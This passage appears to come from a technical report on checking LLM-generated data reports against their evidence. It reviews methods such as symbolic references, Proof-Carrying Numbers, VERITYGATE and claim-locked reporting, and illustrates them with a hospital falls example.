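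That second ability is harder to score in a benchmark. To grade the insights that a model draws from a table, *Data Analysis in the Wild* takes each insight on a reference list, finds the closest one in the model's answer, and averages how well they match. A model that listed 50 findings could score well if the important ones were somewhere among them. The score doesn't penalise a model for burying the main point, so it can't show whether the model judges importance well. A separate score for the model's summary might show this.

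*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that a valuable benchmark can still under-specify the process of exploratory analysis, in which nobody has yet decided what to look for.

The design of *SleuthBench* (2026) is closer to the choice that builders face. *SleuthBench* plants statistical patterns in public tables, so the correct findings are known in advance, and lets an AI agent analyse the data by any method. It also varies whether the agent has access to structured statistical evidence, such as the effect of each variable on an outcome. For the hospital, the test would add falls to the incident table for nights when ward B was short of staff, then compare an agent that has only that table with one that also has the pipeline's results. Unlike layer replacement, this comparison can reward a model for finding something that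 the pipeline's developers never wrote a rule for.

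## Checking the numbers and names in the text against the results

A model that receives correct results can still misreport them. In the sleep experiment, 0.7% of the numbers were wrong even with the full pipeline. Developers have built several kinds of software to catch such mistakes or make them impossible. How much a report needs this software depends first on how often models make these mistakes.

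### How reliably models copy numbers

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models to exactly copy strings of zeros and ones or lists of measurements. The models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones.

The researchers suspect that a model finds its place in the input by looking for the last few characters it wrote, then writes whatever came next there. If those characters occur in many places, the model can continue from the wrong one. The researchers deliberately chose repetitive inputs, and accuracy fell as the repetition increased. The six counts in the ward table are nothing like those inputs, but ten years of monthly counts, most of them between 10 and 15, would be a little closer.

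The length of a list also affects whether a model copies it correctly. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to copy 100, 300 or 500 very long decimals into a computer program. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b copied all 100 correctly in every run, but no model copied all 300. The best attempts at 500 contained about 270 of the numbers, so some models may have reached a limit on output length rather than misread digits. Testing gpt-oss-120b only on short lists would not have revealed its failures on longer ones.

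*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly small models on more ordinary tables. On one set of questions, 5.7% to 46.5% of responses, depending on the model, cited a wrong value or left out a necessary one. Telling one model not to omit, miscite or invent anything lowered its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. These rates include errors made during reasoning, and almost half of that model's faulty responses still reached the right answer. Another model identified the errors and was right about 93% of the time, so the lowest rates could consist largely of its own mistakes.

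Models can get names wrong too. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines one case in which a small model explained a loan applicant's risk. Software had given the model the four factors that mattered most. The model attributed the risk to the applicant's age, which was not one of the four, and left out the size of the loan, the most important factor. It made these errors even though the developers had set it to produce the same text every time, a setting that makes the output consistent but not necessarily accurate.

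A strong model with a short evidence record will make few such errors, as the sleep reports showed. But a manager who has read fifty accurate reports is unlikely to look up the numbers in the next one, so there is still a case for having software check them.

### Letting software fill in the values

One solution is to stop the model from typing numbers at all. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, proposed a method called SymGen, in which the model writes a pointer to a field in the data. For ward A, it might write:

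`Ward A had {ward_a.falls_2025} falls in 2025.`

The model writes a pointer to a data field in place of the number, and software looks up the field and prints "Ward A had 12 falls in 2025." The model can't turn 12 into 14 because it never writes the number. It can also write a formula containing pointers, so that software calculates a change such as a 20% drop. The model still writes a new sentence each time instead of filling in a template.

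The researchers tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on basketball statistics. They checked the pointers by hand and found more than 99.5% of them correct. For comparison, they had software link each number in finished text to a field with the same value. Only 35% to 46% of those links were correct, because a basketball table contains the same number many times.

The ward table has this problem on a small scale, since 13 is both ward B's count for 2025 and ward C's count for 2024. A check that only looks for a number somewhere in the record would accept "Ward C had 13 falls in 2025", although the right number is 15.

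Pointers also make it easier for people to check a text. Sixty people looked for errors in basketball reports, and for some of the reports they could hover over a number to see where it came from. They decided 20% faster with this help but were no better at finding the errors.

SymGen sometimes produces a pointer to a field that doesn't exist. Depending on the model and the task, this happened in up to 4% of the texts, which then contained the word "undefined" in place of a value. Software can easily detect this error. A pointer to the wrong field is worse because it puts a real number in the wrong place. The model can also still type a number as ordinary text, and nothing checks the words around a value. In "Falls in ward A rose to 12", the pointer to the 12 can be correct even if falls went down. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) goes further and has software write all the numerical content,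 with the direction and permitted strength of each finding already fixed, and the model adds only short connecting paragraphs.

### Marking the numbers that pass a rule

People increasingly ask chatbots for official statistics, including those the World Bank publishes. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a protocol developed at the World Bank for showing readers which numbers match the data. The model writes each number and tags it with the identifier of an entry in the evidence record. The entry holds the value, its unit, what it measures, and the place and time it refers to. Software compares the number with the entry under a stated rule, and the display adds a tick or a warning.

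Suppose the hospital's pipeline has computed that total falls rose by 5.263% (from 38 to 40). The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | What the model writes | Display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact equality | Falls rose by 5.3% | Warning |
| Equality after rounding to one decimal | Falls rose by 5.3% | Tick |
| Within half a percentage point, with a word such as "about" | Falls rose by about 5% | Tick |
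| Within half a percentage point, with a word such as "about" | Falls rose by 5% | Warning |

Another rule accepts different ways of writing the same quantity, such as "12K" for 12,000. A number without a tag gets no mark, and readers are supposed to treat it as unverified. The display adds the marks after the model has finished, so a model can't get a number approved by typing a tick next to it.

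The rounding rule, as Solatorio defines it, can accept a wrong number because the software rounds both numbers before comparing them. "Falls rose by 5.34%" would pass against a computed result of 5.263%, because both round to 5.3%, even though the correct figure to two decimals is 5.26%. A developer who uses this rule should also limit how many decimals the model may write.

The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* gives a good argument for such marks. Developers usually report a model's average accuracy, but a policymaker needs to know whether the particular number on the screen matches the official one. A citation doesn't guarantee a match either, since a model can cite the right dataset and still misquote it.

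The mark covers only the number, however, as an example in Solatorio's demonstration shows. A user asked for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, and the record gave 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote that growth "is projected to be 5.69%". Under the exact rule, the display put a warning on the number, which the model had rounded correctly. It did not flag the word "projected", although the retrieved data did not describe the figure as a projection.

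Solatorio warns that readers may take a tick as approval of the whole sentence, and leaves it to later work to study how readers respond. Early experiments suggested that models tag their numbers reasonably often, but the paper gives no rate. The protocol can't yet verify a number the model derived from several entries, so the 20% drop in ward A could get a tick only if the pipeline had computed it and given it an entry.

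Other systems check numbers without relying on the model to tag them. *Nomad* (2026), which writes long research reports, uses software to extract every number from the text and look for it first in the sources cited nearby, then in the report's other sources. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automated research system that compares every number in a results table with a list of measured values. If no measured value is within 1%, software replaces the number with dashes. Both methods can catch a number that the model made up and didn't tag. But searching by value brings back the problem of the two 13s, so it works better alongside tags than in place of them.

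### VERITYGATE's four checks

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) adds checks on names and on the kind of evidence behind each claim. The model writes its report as a list of claims. With each claim, it fills in a form for software to check, declaring the claim's type, the entries in the evidence record that support it, and the names and numbers it mentions.

Suppose the hospital's record has an entry E1 with ward A's two counts and an entry E7 comparing the three wards. The model writes, "Ward A was the only ward to improve, with falls down from 15 to 12." It labels the sentence a comparison and cites E1.

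| Check | What the model declared | What the software looks for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence identifiers | E1 | An entry with that identifier | Pass |
| Entities | Ward A | The name on a list of allowed names | Pass |
| Numbers | 15 and 12 | Both numbers on a list of allowed numbers | Pass |
| Claim type | Comparison | At least one cited entry that contains a comparison | Fail |

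The claim is true, and the record contains an entry that supports it, but the model cited the wrong entry. The software rejects the claim and can send the model an error message with the rule that a comparison must cite a comparison entry. The model can then rewrite its list of claims once. The software keeps whichever list has fewer failures, and the reader sees only the claims that pass. Checking a typical report takes about nine millionths of a second, so time is no reason to leave the check out.

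Gupta tested the system on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best combination under fixed rules, chose one to three cards for each of 50 invented spending profiles. It did this for each of three goals, such as earning cashback, for a total of 150 cases. Three models then explained the choices. Their prompts included the full evidence and the lists of allowed names and numbers.

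| Model | Claims that passed before repair | Claims that passed after repair | Passing claims per report before repair | Passing claims per report after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Before repair, the software rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's. If all the rejected claims were false, even Sonnet would be useless for writing reports.

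### What a rejection means

Nearly all the rejections came from the claim-type rule. After repair, all 841 of Sonnet's failing claims broke that rule, and only one also had a number error. Without the rule, the software would have rejected one of Sonnet's roughly 1,840 claims, about 7% of Llama's, and 10% to 15% of GPT-4o mini's.

The models' original prompt showed the type of each entry but left out the claim-type rules, such as the rule that a claim justifying a card's annual fee had to cite the calculation of when the fee pays for itself. The error messages in the repair step included these rules, but the models still often cited something else. A second round of repair made no clear difference for Sonnet.

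In a smaller rerun, 138 of the 139 claims that broke the rule cited at least one entry, so the usual problem was a wrong citation rather than a missing one. Wrong citations matter to an auditor who wants to trace a claim to its source, but they don't make the claim false.

The number check also rejected correct numbers because it compared them as strings of characters, so 2400.0 did not match 2400.00. In one case, the text correctly gave two amounts as $2400.00 and $6000.00, but the model entered the second as 6000.0 on the form, and the claim failed. Solatorio's exact rule compares values and would have accepted it. Haque and colleagues also require identical strings, but they were testing whether models can copy, whereas a ward manager doesn't care whether a report says 20% or 20.0%.

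Mistakes in the other direction are more worrying, because they reach the reader. The software checks only the names and numbers the model lists on the form, so it misses any the model leaves off. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, but it passed because the model had listed no names or numbers.

A complete form doesn't guarantee that the text is correct, because the software accepts any number on the list for that case, whether or not it comes from the cited evidence. The list typically has 80 to 110 entries. The software also accepts 0, 1, 2 and 3 everywhere, so "Ward C had 2 fewer falls than in 2024" would pass the number check, although ward C had 2 more.

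Four false sentences about the wards show how much each method depends on what the model chooses to point to, tag or declare:

| False or unsupported sentence | SymGen | Proof-Carrying Numbers | VERITYGATE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward A had 14 falls in 2025 | Can't happen if the model uses a pointer to a count | Warning, if the model tags the number | Rejected, if the model declares the number |
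| Ward C had 13 falls in 2025 | Appears if the model points to ward B's count | Tick, if the model tags ward B's entry | Passes |
| Ward D had 12 falls in 2025 | Appears if the model types the ward's name | Tick, if the model tags ward A's entry | Rejected, if the model declares the name |
| Ward A had 12 falls thanks to hourly rounds | Appears | Tick on the 12 | Passes, if the model doesn't declare the rounds |

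A developer could fix the second and third rows by having software fill in the ward, the year and the count together from a single entry, and reject any name or number the model types itself. That would work for a sentence that reports one count, but sentences that combine several entries would need a rule for each combination, and the text would start to look like a template.

VERITYGATE rejects some true claims and accepts some false ones, so its rejection rate neither estimates the share of false claims nor sets an upper limit on it. Gupta says that these rejection rates are not rates of hallucinated prose, and tried to find out how well the checks match human judgement.

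Three people with computer science backgrounds judged whether each of 25 claims mentioned only names and numbers that appeared in the evidence. The software had accepted 10 of the claims, and one of the first three checks had rejected the other 15. The raters' majority verdict matched the software's on 12 of the 24 claims that could be compared, about what chance would produce.

Gupta takes this as support for automatic checking, because the raters agreed with one another in only 74% of comparisons on average, while the software always gives the same verdict. This argument is weak, because a program that wrongly rejects 6000.0 every time is also consistent. All three raters disagreed with the software on five claims, four mainly because of number formats and one because of the undeclared phrase. The other seven of the 12 disagreements lack such a clear explanation.

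In a second study, the raters judged whether the cited evidence reasonably supported each of 25 claims that had broken the claim-type rule. In 22 cases, the majority agreed with the software that it did not. One rater was more lenient and accepted a record of total earnings as support for a comparison. The study supports the view that the models cited the wrong entries, but the raters did not judge whether the claims were true. It also included no claims that had passed the rule, so it can't show how many bad citations the rule misses.

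### Why the share and the number belong together

A model can raise the share of its claims that pass by writing fewer claims. Suppose it writes ten claims about the wards and six pass. After the error messages, it writes only four, safer claims, and three pass. The share rises from 60% to 75%, but the manager gets three passing claims instead of six.

Something like this happened to two of the three models. Repair raised Sonnet's share by about two percentage points, but its reports lost an average of half a claim each. Llama's share hardly changed, and its reports lost an average of 0.7 claims each. Only GPT-4o mini clearly improved its share without delivering fewer claims, and its gain of about one claim per seven reports was small enough to be chance.

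A model can also seem to do better with worse input if it is judged only by the share of its claims that pass. Gupta gave the models a second version of each task with only a brief summary of the recommendation instead of the full evidence. Before repair, 26.1% of GPT-4o mini's claims passed in this version, compared with 19.7% when it had the evidence. But the summary version produced fewer passing claims per report, 1.29 compared with 1.60.

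The number of claims delivered is also misleading on its own. A model could write "Ward A had 12 falls in 2025" five times in slightly different words and deliver five passing claims. A larger number also doesn't show which claims passed. If the software rejects the sentence about the hospital total because of a bad citation and keeps the one about ward A, the manager reads only the good news. Each remaining sentence is true, but in enforcing premise 4, that the text adds nothing, the filter has broken premise 3, that the text preserves every result.

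This trade-off also occurs outside credit cards. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six kinds of check, in which voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not correct wrong ones. It recommends tracking how much a system delivers as well as how accurate it is.

For a report with a fixed set of required findings, a developer can measure the loss by listing those findings and checking whether each one reached the reader. If one is missing, software can add it with a template. Gupta suggests a template as one remedy for reports in which too little survives. Even after repair, 24.7% of reports from GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, contained no passing claims, compared with 1.3% of Sonnet's. Gupta didn't test a template on all 150 cases. It would probably have passed every check, since its developers would have written the citations and number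 formats. The experiment therefore can't show that the models' explanations were worth checking.

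## Keeping the direction, scope and strength of a finding

A report can pass every check on its numbers and names and still misstate a result. Suppose the hospital's evidence record includes ward A's rise in falls per bed after it closed ten beds, and a test showing that its drop from 15 falls to 12 could easily be chance. The record also shows that falls among patients over 80 dropped from 9 to 5, while falls among younger patients rose from 6 to 7. Every number in these sentences comes from that record:

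| What goes wrong | Sentence | What the record supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction is reversed | Ward A had more falls in 2025 than in 2024 (15 and 12) | It had fewer |
| A condition is missing | Falls in ward A dropped from 9 to 5 | Only falls among patients over 80 did |
| The wording is too strong | The drop from 15 to 12 is clear evidence that ward A is safer | Chance could easily explain the drop |
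| A qualifying result is missing | Ward A had 12 falls, down from 15 | Falls per bed rose |

The last sentence is the hardest to catch because it is true. A checker can see the problem only by knowing about a result the sentence leaves out.

Medical researchers call it spin when a paper overstates the benefits of a treatment. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, print two versions of the abstract of a breast cancer trial comparing treatments A and B. In both, the disease progressed at an 8% lower rate with A, with a margin of error from 26% lower to 14% higher. The published version concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, while the other, which researchers rewrote to remove the spin, concludes that A "was not more effective". The published version also leaves out the death rates, which were 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B.

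### How models broaden research findings

Language models often make a finding sound broader than it does in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries generalized a result to a whole category of people or things, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation.

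In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index (BMI). The conclusion of Llama 3.3 70B's summary was that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. It omitted the time limit, the comparison with a placebo and the BMI result.

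These are the numbers of texts with at least one broad conclusion, for 100 abstracts from medical journals:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made inaccuracies more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. It may simply be that the models didn't treat a change of tense as an inaccuracy, but that wouldn't explain why the request made three of them worse.

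The researchers also compared three models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

The measure is strict enough to count a summary as broader if it says coffee "does not" increase irregular heartbeats when the trial found that coffee "did not result in" more of them. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and some readers want to know what a result means for them now. The table is good evidence that models change the scope of findings, but it doesn't show how often the broader claims are false.

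The models in that study are also old. In a later experiment in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), people and models chose a sentence to report a treatment that had worked in a study. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, while only 6% of people did. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek. ChatGPT-5's choices suggest that the habit persisted in a newer model, though choosing a sentence in a survey isn't the same as writing a report.

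Participants also rated past-tense versions of real findings 0.36 points lower on a five-point scale for how widely the finding applied, and very slightly higher for credibility. So a developer who makes a system report results in the past tense probably won't lose readers' trust.

### Settling the claims before the model writes

Telling a model to be careful is evidently unreliable. *Provenance Before Prose* proposes claim-locked reporting, in which software settles what the report may claim before the model writes anything. It works in six steps:

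1. Statistical software computes the results and stores them in the evidence record.
2. Software turns the results into a list of permitted claims, called the claim ledger. Each claim points to the results behind it and carries its numbers, its direction and an initial limit on how strongly the report may state it. If a pointer doesn't lead to a result, the software doesn't create the claim.
3. A risk audit compares each claim with a fixed list of ways in which such results can mislead, and marks the risks that apply.
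4. Further rules turn those risks into limits on wording. They can lower the permitted strength, forbid certain phrases or keep the claim out of the report. They can never raise the strength.
5. Software prints the numbers, tables, names and directions from the ledger.
6. The model writes short paragraphs to connect this material, with the limits on wording in its instructions. If it leaves out a required section, the system produces no report.

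For ward A, one claim could include both the drop in falls and the rise in falls per bed. The software would then never print the drop without the rise that qualifies it.

Wording is less protected than numbers. Software prints the numbers, but the limits on wording are only instructions that the model might not follow. A developer could add a text search for the forbidden phrases, but it would miss paraphrases.

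### 10,041 connections, then 8

The paper's main example uses functional MRI, which tracks activity in different regions of the brain. Two regions count as connected to the extent that their activity rises and falls together. The researchers divided the brain into 246 regions, which gives 246 × 245 / 2 = 30,135 pairs. They compared these connections in 248 obese people and 180 people of normal weight.

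After the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, 10,041 connections, about a third of all pairs, differed between the groups. When they repeated the analysis and adjusted for BMI, only 8 differences remained.

That collapse isn't surprising, because BMI also defined the groups, with 30 or more counted as obese and below 25 as normal weight. The adjusted analysis therefore tests whether being in the obese group is linked to any brain difference beyond what BMI already accounts for.

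A model that picked the first count could write, "Obesity has an independent effect on 10,041 brain connections." The number is right, but the analysis that tested for an independent difference found only eight. The word "effect" also suggests a cause, which a comparison of two groups can't establish.

Claim-locked reporting puts both counts in one entry of the ledger:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
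| Source | The analyses before and after the adjustment |
| Numbers | 10,041 connections, 8 connections, a 99.9% drop |
| Direction | The group difference disappears after adjustment for BMI |
| Risk | The groups were defined by the same variable used for the adjustment |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden phrases | "independent obesity effect", "obesity-specific mechanism" |

The report can then say, for example, "The groups differed in 10,041 connections before adjustment for BMI and in 8 afterwards, so the difference between them may largely reflect BMI." Software computes the two counts, and the model adds the cautious explanation.

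Even the permitted sentence needs the word "may", because BMI almost determines which group a person is in, and the adjusted analysis therefore has very little information for separating BMI from group membership. Most differences would probably lose statistical significance even if crossing the threshold for obesity did matter. The researchers treat the example as a test of reporting rather than a finding about obesity. Someone still had to understand the statistics well enough to write the rule, and a poor rule would put the same poor explanation into every report.

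### A template whose slots the model fills

The researchers compared claim-locked reporting with six other methods. In the most similar, which they call a hybrid template, the model reads the evidence record and chooses values for the template's slots, and software then prints the sentences. This method can print 10,041 correctly and leave out the 8, because nothing requires the two numbers to appear together.

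The other five methods let the model write the text itself. Two recent models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeatedly wrote reports from the same results with every method. The brain-imaging reports covered the people described above and a second group of 712 adults. The other reports described results from 200 clinical trials.

The researchers measured agreement by calculating how much the numbers in repeated reports overlapped. They also counted sentences that used words such as "robust" or "causal" without a word of caution.

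| Method | Agreement on numbers, brain imaging | Strong sentences per brain report | Agreement on numbers, trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes freely | 32.3% | 2.95 | 74.7% |
| Instructions to be faithful | 26.0% | 1.95 | 85.9% |
| Fixed output format | 22.0% | 1.85 | 90.0% |
| Model must cite the evidence | 24.1% | 1.50 | 73.2% |
| Second pass to correct the draft | 15.2% | 2.75 | 74.8% |
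| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 | 79.5% |
| Claim-locked reporting | 98.5% | 0.75 | 100% |

How closely two reports agree doesn't show whether they are right. They can differ because they select different true findings, but a hospital would still have a problem if two managers requested the same monthly report and read about different wards.

The 37.4-point gap between claim-locked reporting and the hybrid template for brain imaging has a wide margin of error (about 15 to 60 points) because each method produced only 20 reports. The 20.5-point gap for trials is much more certain (about 18 to 23 points). But on trials, the hybrid template did worse than two methods in which the model wrote all the text. Those reports were short and contained few numbers, so the models had less to vary.

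The hybrid template also allowed numbers that weren't in the evidence. The researchers checked the suspicious numbers in 800 trial reports per method by hand and found unsupported results in 2.5% of the hybrid reports, 5.9% of the freely written ones and none of the claim-locked ones.

### Reversed directions in trial reports

Reversing the direction of a finding is probably the worst of these mistakes, because it can make a harmful treatment look helpful. Automatic scores can miss this, so a reviewer read 840 reports on 30 of the trials without knowing which method had produced each one. A second reviewer labelled 50 of the reports and agreed with the first on 49.

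| Method | Direction kept | Direction reversed | Direction unclear | Share reversed, where clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes freely | 103 | 14 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Instructions to be faithful | 102 | 10 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Fixed output format | 103 | 13 | 4 | 11.2% |
| Model must cite the evidence | 102 | 6 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Second pass to correct the draft | 98 | 11 | 11 | 10.1% |
| Hybrid template | 102 | 17 | 1 | 14.3% |
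| Claim-locked reporting | 116 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

According to the paper, every method received the same evidence, and each trial's record included a label for whether the outcome had increased or decreased. The models often got the direction wrong, even though the label meant they didn't have to work it out from the numbers. A model could make this mistake by swapping the treatment with the one it was compared against.

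Each method produced four reports on each trial, so its 120 reports aren't independent tests. The hybrid template's 17 reversals could come from as few as five difficult trials. So the exact rates are uncertain, and the ranking of the six other methods means little.

### How much of the gain follows from the design

Much of claim-locked reporting's advantage follows from how it works. If software prints the same numbers from the same list, repeated reports will agree, and if it copies the direction from a label that people have already checked, the report will almost always keep that direction. The researchers accept that a high absolute score is expected, and put more weight on the gap between their method and the hybrid template.

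They also tested the parts of the method separately on brain imaging:

| What the system includes | Agreement on numbers | Strong sentences per report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 2.25 |
| List of claims, with the model writing the numbers | 85.0% | 1.60 |
| List of claims, with software printing the numbers | 98.0% | 1.40 |
| The same, with the risk audit and limits on wording | 98.5% | 0.75 |

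Most of the gain in agreement came from keeping the list of claims fixed, even when the model wrote the numbers itself. The audit and the limits on wording barely affected agreement but nearly halved the number of strong sentences. Four reviewers who didn't know the methods also found fewer overly strong sentences in claim-locked reports (0.60 on average) than in hybrid ones (1.85).

But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary template, which could link the 10,041 to the 8 just as reliably. The results are therefore strong evidence against letting a model choose the findings when a report must stay the same from run to run, but they give a hospital with a good fixed template no reason to replace it unless readers want the connecting paragraphs.

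*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers separate evidence for restricting the kinds of claim a report may make. The system it describes analyses patient records and writes a report. Each claim in the report must have a certificate linking it to a result and the code behind that result, and the study's design must permit that kind of claim. For example, a descriptive analysis can support a claim of association but not of cause.

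In 36 tasks on liver cancer, 6% of ProCARE's claims lacked support. Without its certificates, the share rose to 26%, and the main failures were unsupported causal and comparative claims. Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, had a rate of 14% on the same tasks without the certificates, so some of the improvement from 26% to 6% may only compensate for a weakness in the rest of ProCARE. The checks that scored the claims also relied partly on the same description of the data that ProCARE used, which probably favours it.

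### Missing null results and rules for each field

The trial test for claim-locked reporting left out every result with no significant difference, because reversing a finding has no clear meaning when the finding has no direction. This is a serious gap, since writers are strongly tempted to overstate such results. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result wasn't statistically significant.

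Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the abstracts of 30 cancer trials with no significant main result, each in a version with spin and a version without it, and asked them to rate the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than the 0.71 points found for human experts in an earlier study. The models' plain-language summaries also seemed to pass the spin on, but the summaries were judged by other models that were susceptible to spin themselves.

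The paper on claim-locked reporting notes that a claim ledger would need a separate entry for a null result, with rules against words that imply a benefit, but it doesn't test this. The method also wouldn't correct spin already in the evidence record.

Somebody also has to write the risk rules for each field. The rules for brain imaging cover problems such as people moving their heads in the scanner. A hospital would need rules for changes in bed numbers, small counts and new ways of reporting falls. If nobody had thought to write a rule for bed numbers, the audit would accept "Ward A had 12 falls, down from 15".

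A model also helped set some of the initial limits on wording. It helped judge how well the literature supported claims that related the brain-imaging results to earlier research, and the researchers fixed that judgement before any report was written. An overly generous judgement would leave the claim too strong unless one of the risk rules happened to lower it, and nothing later could correct an overly cautious one, because the rules can only lower the permitted strength.

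### Wording that is too weak

A report can also misstate a finding by making it sound weaker than it is. The tests of claim-locked reporting counted strong sentences and words of caution, but not claims weaker than the evidence justified. A system that put "may" in every sentence would have done well on both measures.

In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) show that a fixed rule can badly understate the support for a conclusion. They collected 96 conclusions from 16 sets of research papers, and people rated the support for each one as moderate or weak. A rule then assigned its own ratings from features such as the number of supporting papers and the gaps in their evidence. Of the 61 conclusions that people had rated moderate, the rule gave 59 a lower rating and only 2 the same rating.

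The rule often treated a limited claim as an unsupported one. If a paper showed that a system did well on a certain test, the rule lowered the rating because nobody had tried the system in real use, even when the conclusion mentioned only the test. For the hospital, the same mistake would be to weaken "Ward A had three fewer falls than in 2024" because nobody knows why the number dropped, even though the sentence makes no claim about the cause.

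The comparison was somewhat unfair to the rule, because it could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", while people had only two options. The rule gave one of these extra answers for 37 of the 59 conclusions. But it also lowered 22 from moderate to weak, so the extra options don't explain all of its mistakes. Models that rated the conclusions directly agreed with people 64% to 69% of the time, but always answering "moderate" would have scored 64%.

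Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, offers a more balanced precedent. It suggests wording based on both the size of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reproduces Cochrane's table of suggested wording. For a moderate effect, a review can say that a treatment "reduces" an outcome if the certainty is high, or "probably reduces" it if the certainty is moderate. For a small effect, the review adds "slightly".

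Peters and Chin-Yee would count "reduces" as a broad conclusion because it is in the present tense without stated limits. Cochrane permits "reduces" when the evidence is good enough, and its reviews usually draw on several studies. A ban on the present tense would therefore make some well-supported findings sound too weak. A developer can use a table like Cochrane's to keep wording from being too strong or too weak, but somebody still has to judge how certain the evidence is.

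Cochrane also has wording for treatments that make "little to no difference", to be used only when the evidence supports that conclusion. Ward A's count doesn't support it. If falls happen independently and the number of patients stayed the same, a change from 15 falls to 12 is consistent with anything from a drop of about 60% in the underlying risk to a rise of about 70%. The hospital's rules would need another option, such as "Ward A had three fewer falls, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the risk changed."

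## When the pipeline is wrong or answers the wrong question

Checking a text against the evidence record doesn't catch mistakes in the record. If a clerk files three of ward A's falls under ward B, software that fills in numbers from the record will print the wrong counts, and software that checks numbers against the record will mark those counts as matching. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of verification. Software can prove that an output meets a stated specification, given the pipeline's inputs. Proving that the output is true of the outside world would also require a formal description of the world, which Koomullil doesn't attempt.

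### Four kinds of upstream error

The mistake can be in the data, the method, a rule or the choice of question:

| Kind of error | Ward example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad data | A clerk files three of ward A's falls under ward B | The original incident reports |
| Wrong method | Software tests ward A's drop as if all falls were independent, but one patient fell five times | A list of falls by patient, and some knowledge of statistics |
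| Outdated rule | The pipeline flags wards with more than 14 falls, a limit that managers set when every ward had 30 beds | The date of the rule and the current number of beds |
| Wrong question | The pipeline counts falls, but the manager wants to know whether the ward is safer | The manager's question |

In all four cases the code meets its specification, so software tests would pass. But premise 2 of the four-premise argument for a narrating model is false in these cases, because the results don't truthfully answer the reader's question.

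An outdated rule is easy to miss because it used to work. The pipeline flagged ward A for 15 falls in 2024 but doesn't flag it for 12 in 2025. The ward now has only 20 beds, so the equivalent limit would be about nine falls.

Models can catch some bad data. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put five kinds of flaw into tables: missing values, obviously wrong entries, implausible extremes, inconsistent formats and contradictions between columns. When OpenAI's o4-mini could run code, it answered every question about the clean tables correctly, but its accuracy on the flawed ones ranged from 41% for contradictions to 83% for extremes, even though the prompt told it to look for all five kinds. Newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model could find the clerk's slip, because 13 falls is a plausible number for ward B and nothing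 else in the table contradicts it.

A wrong method can also produce a plausible result. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. In one example, combining two tables dropped a year of data without an error message. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often such agents fail.

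### Fewer falls but a higher rate

Suppose ward A's data are all correct, but the pipeline doesn't use the second row of this table. A patient-day is one patient spending one day on the ward.

| Ward A | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | 15 | 12 |
| Patient-days | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Falls per 1,000 patient-days | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Like the figure for falls per bed, the statement "Falls in ward A dropped by 20%" is true but misleads a manager who wants to know whether the ward is safer, because the rate of falls rose by a third.

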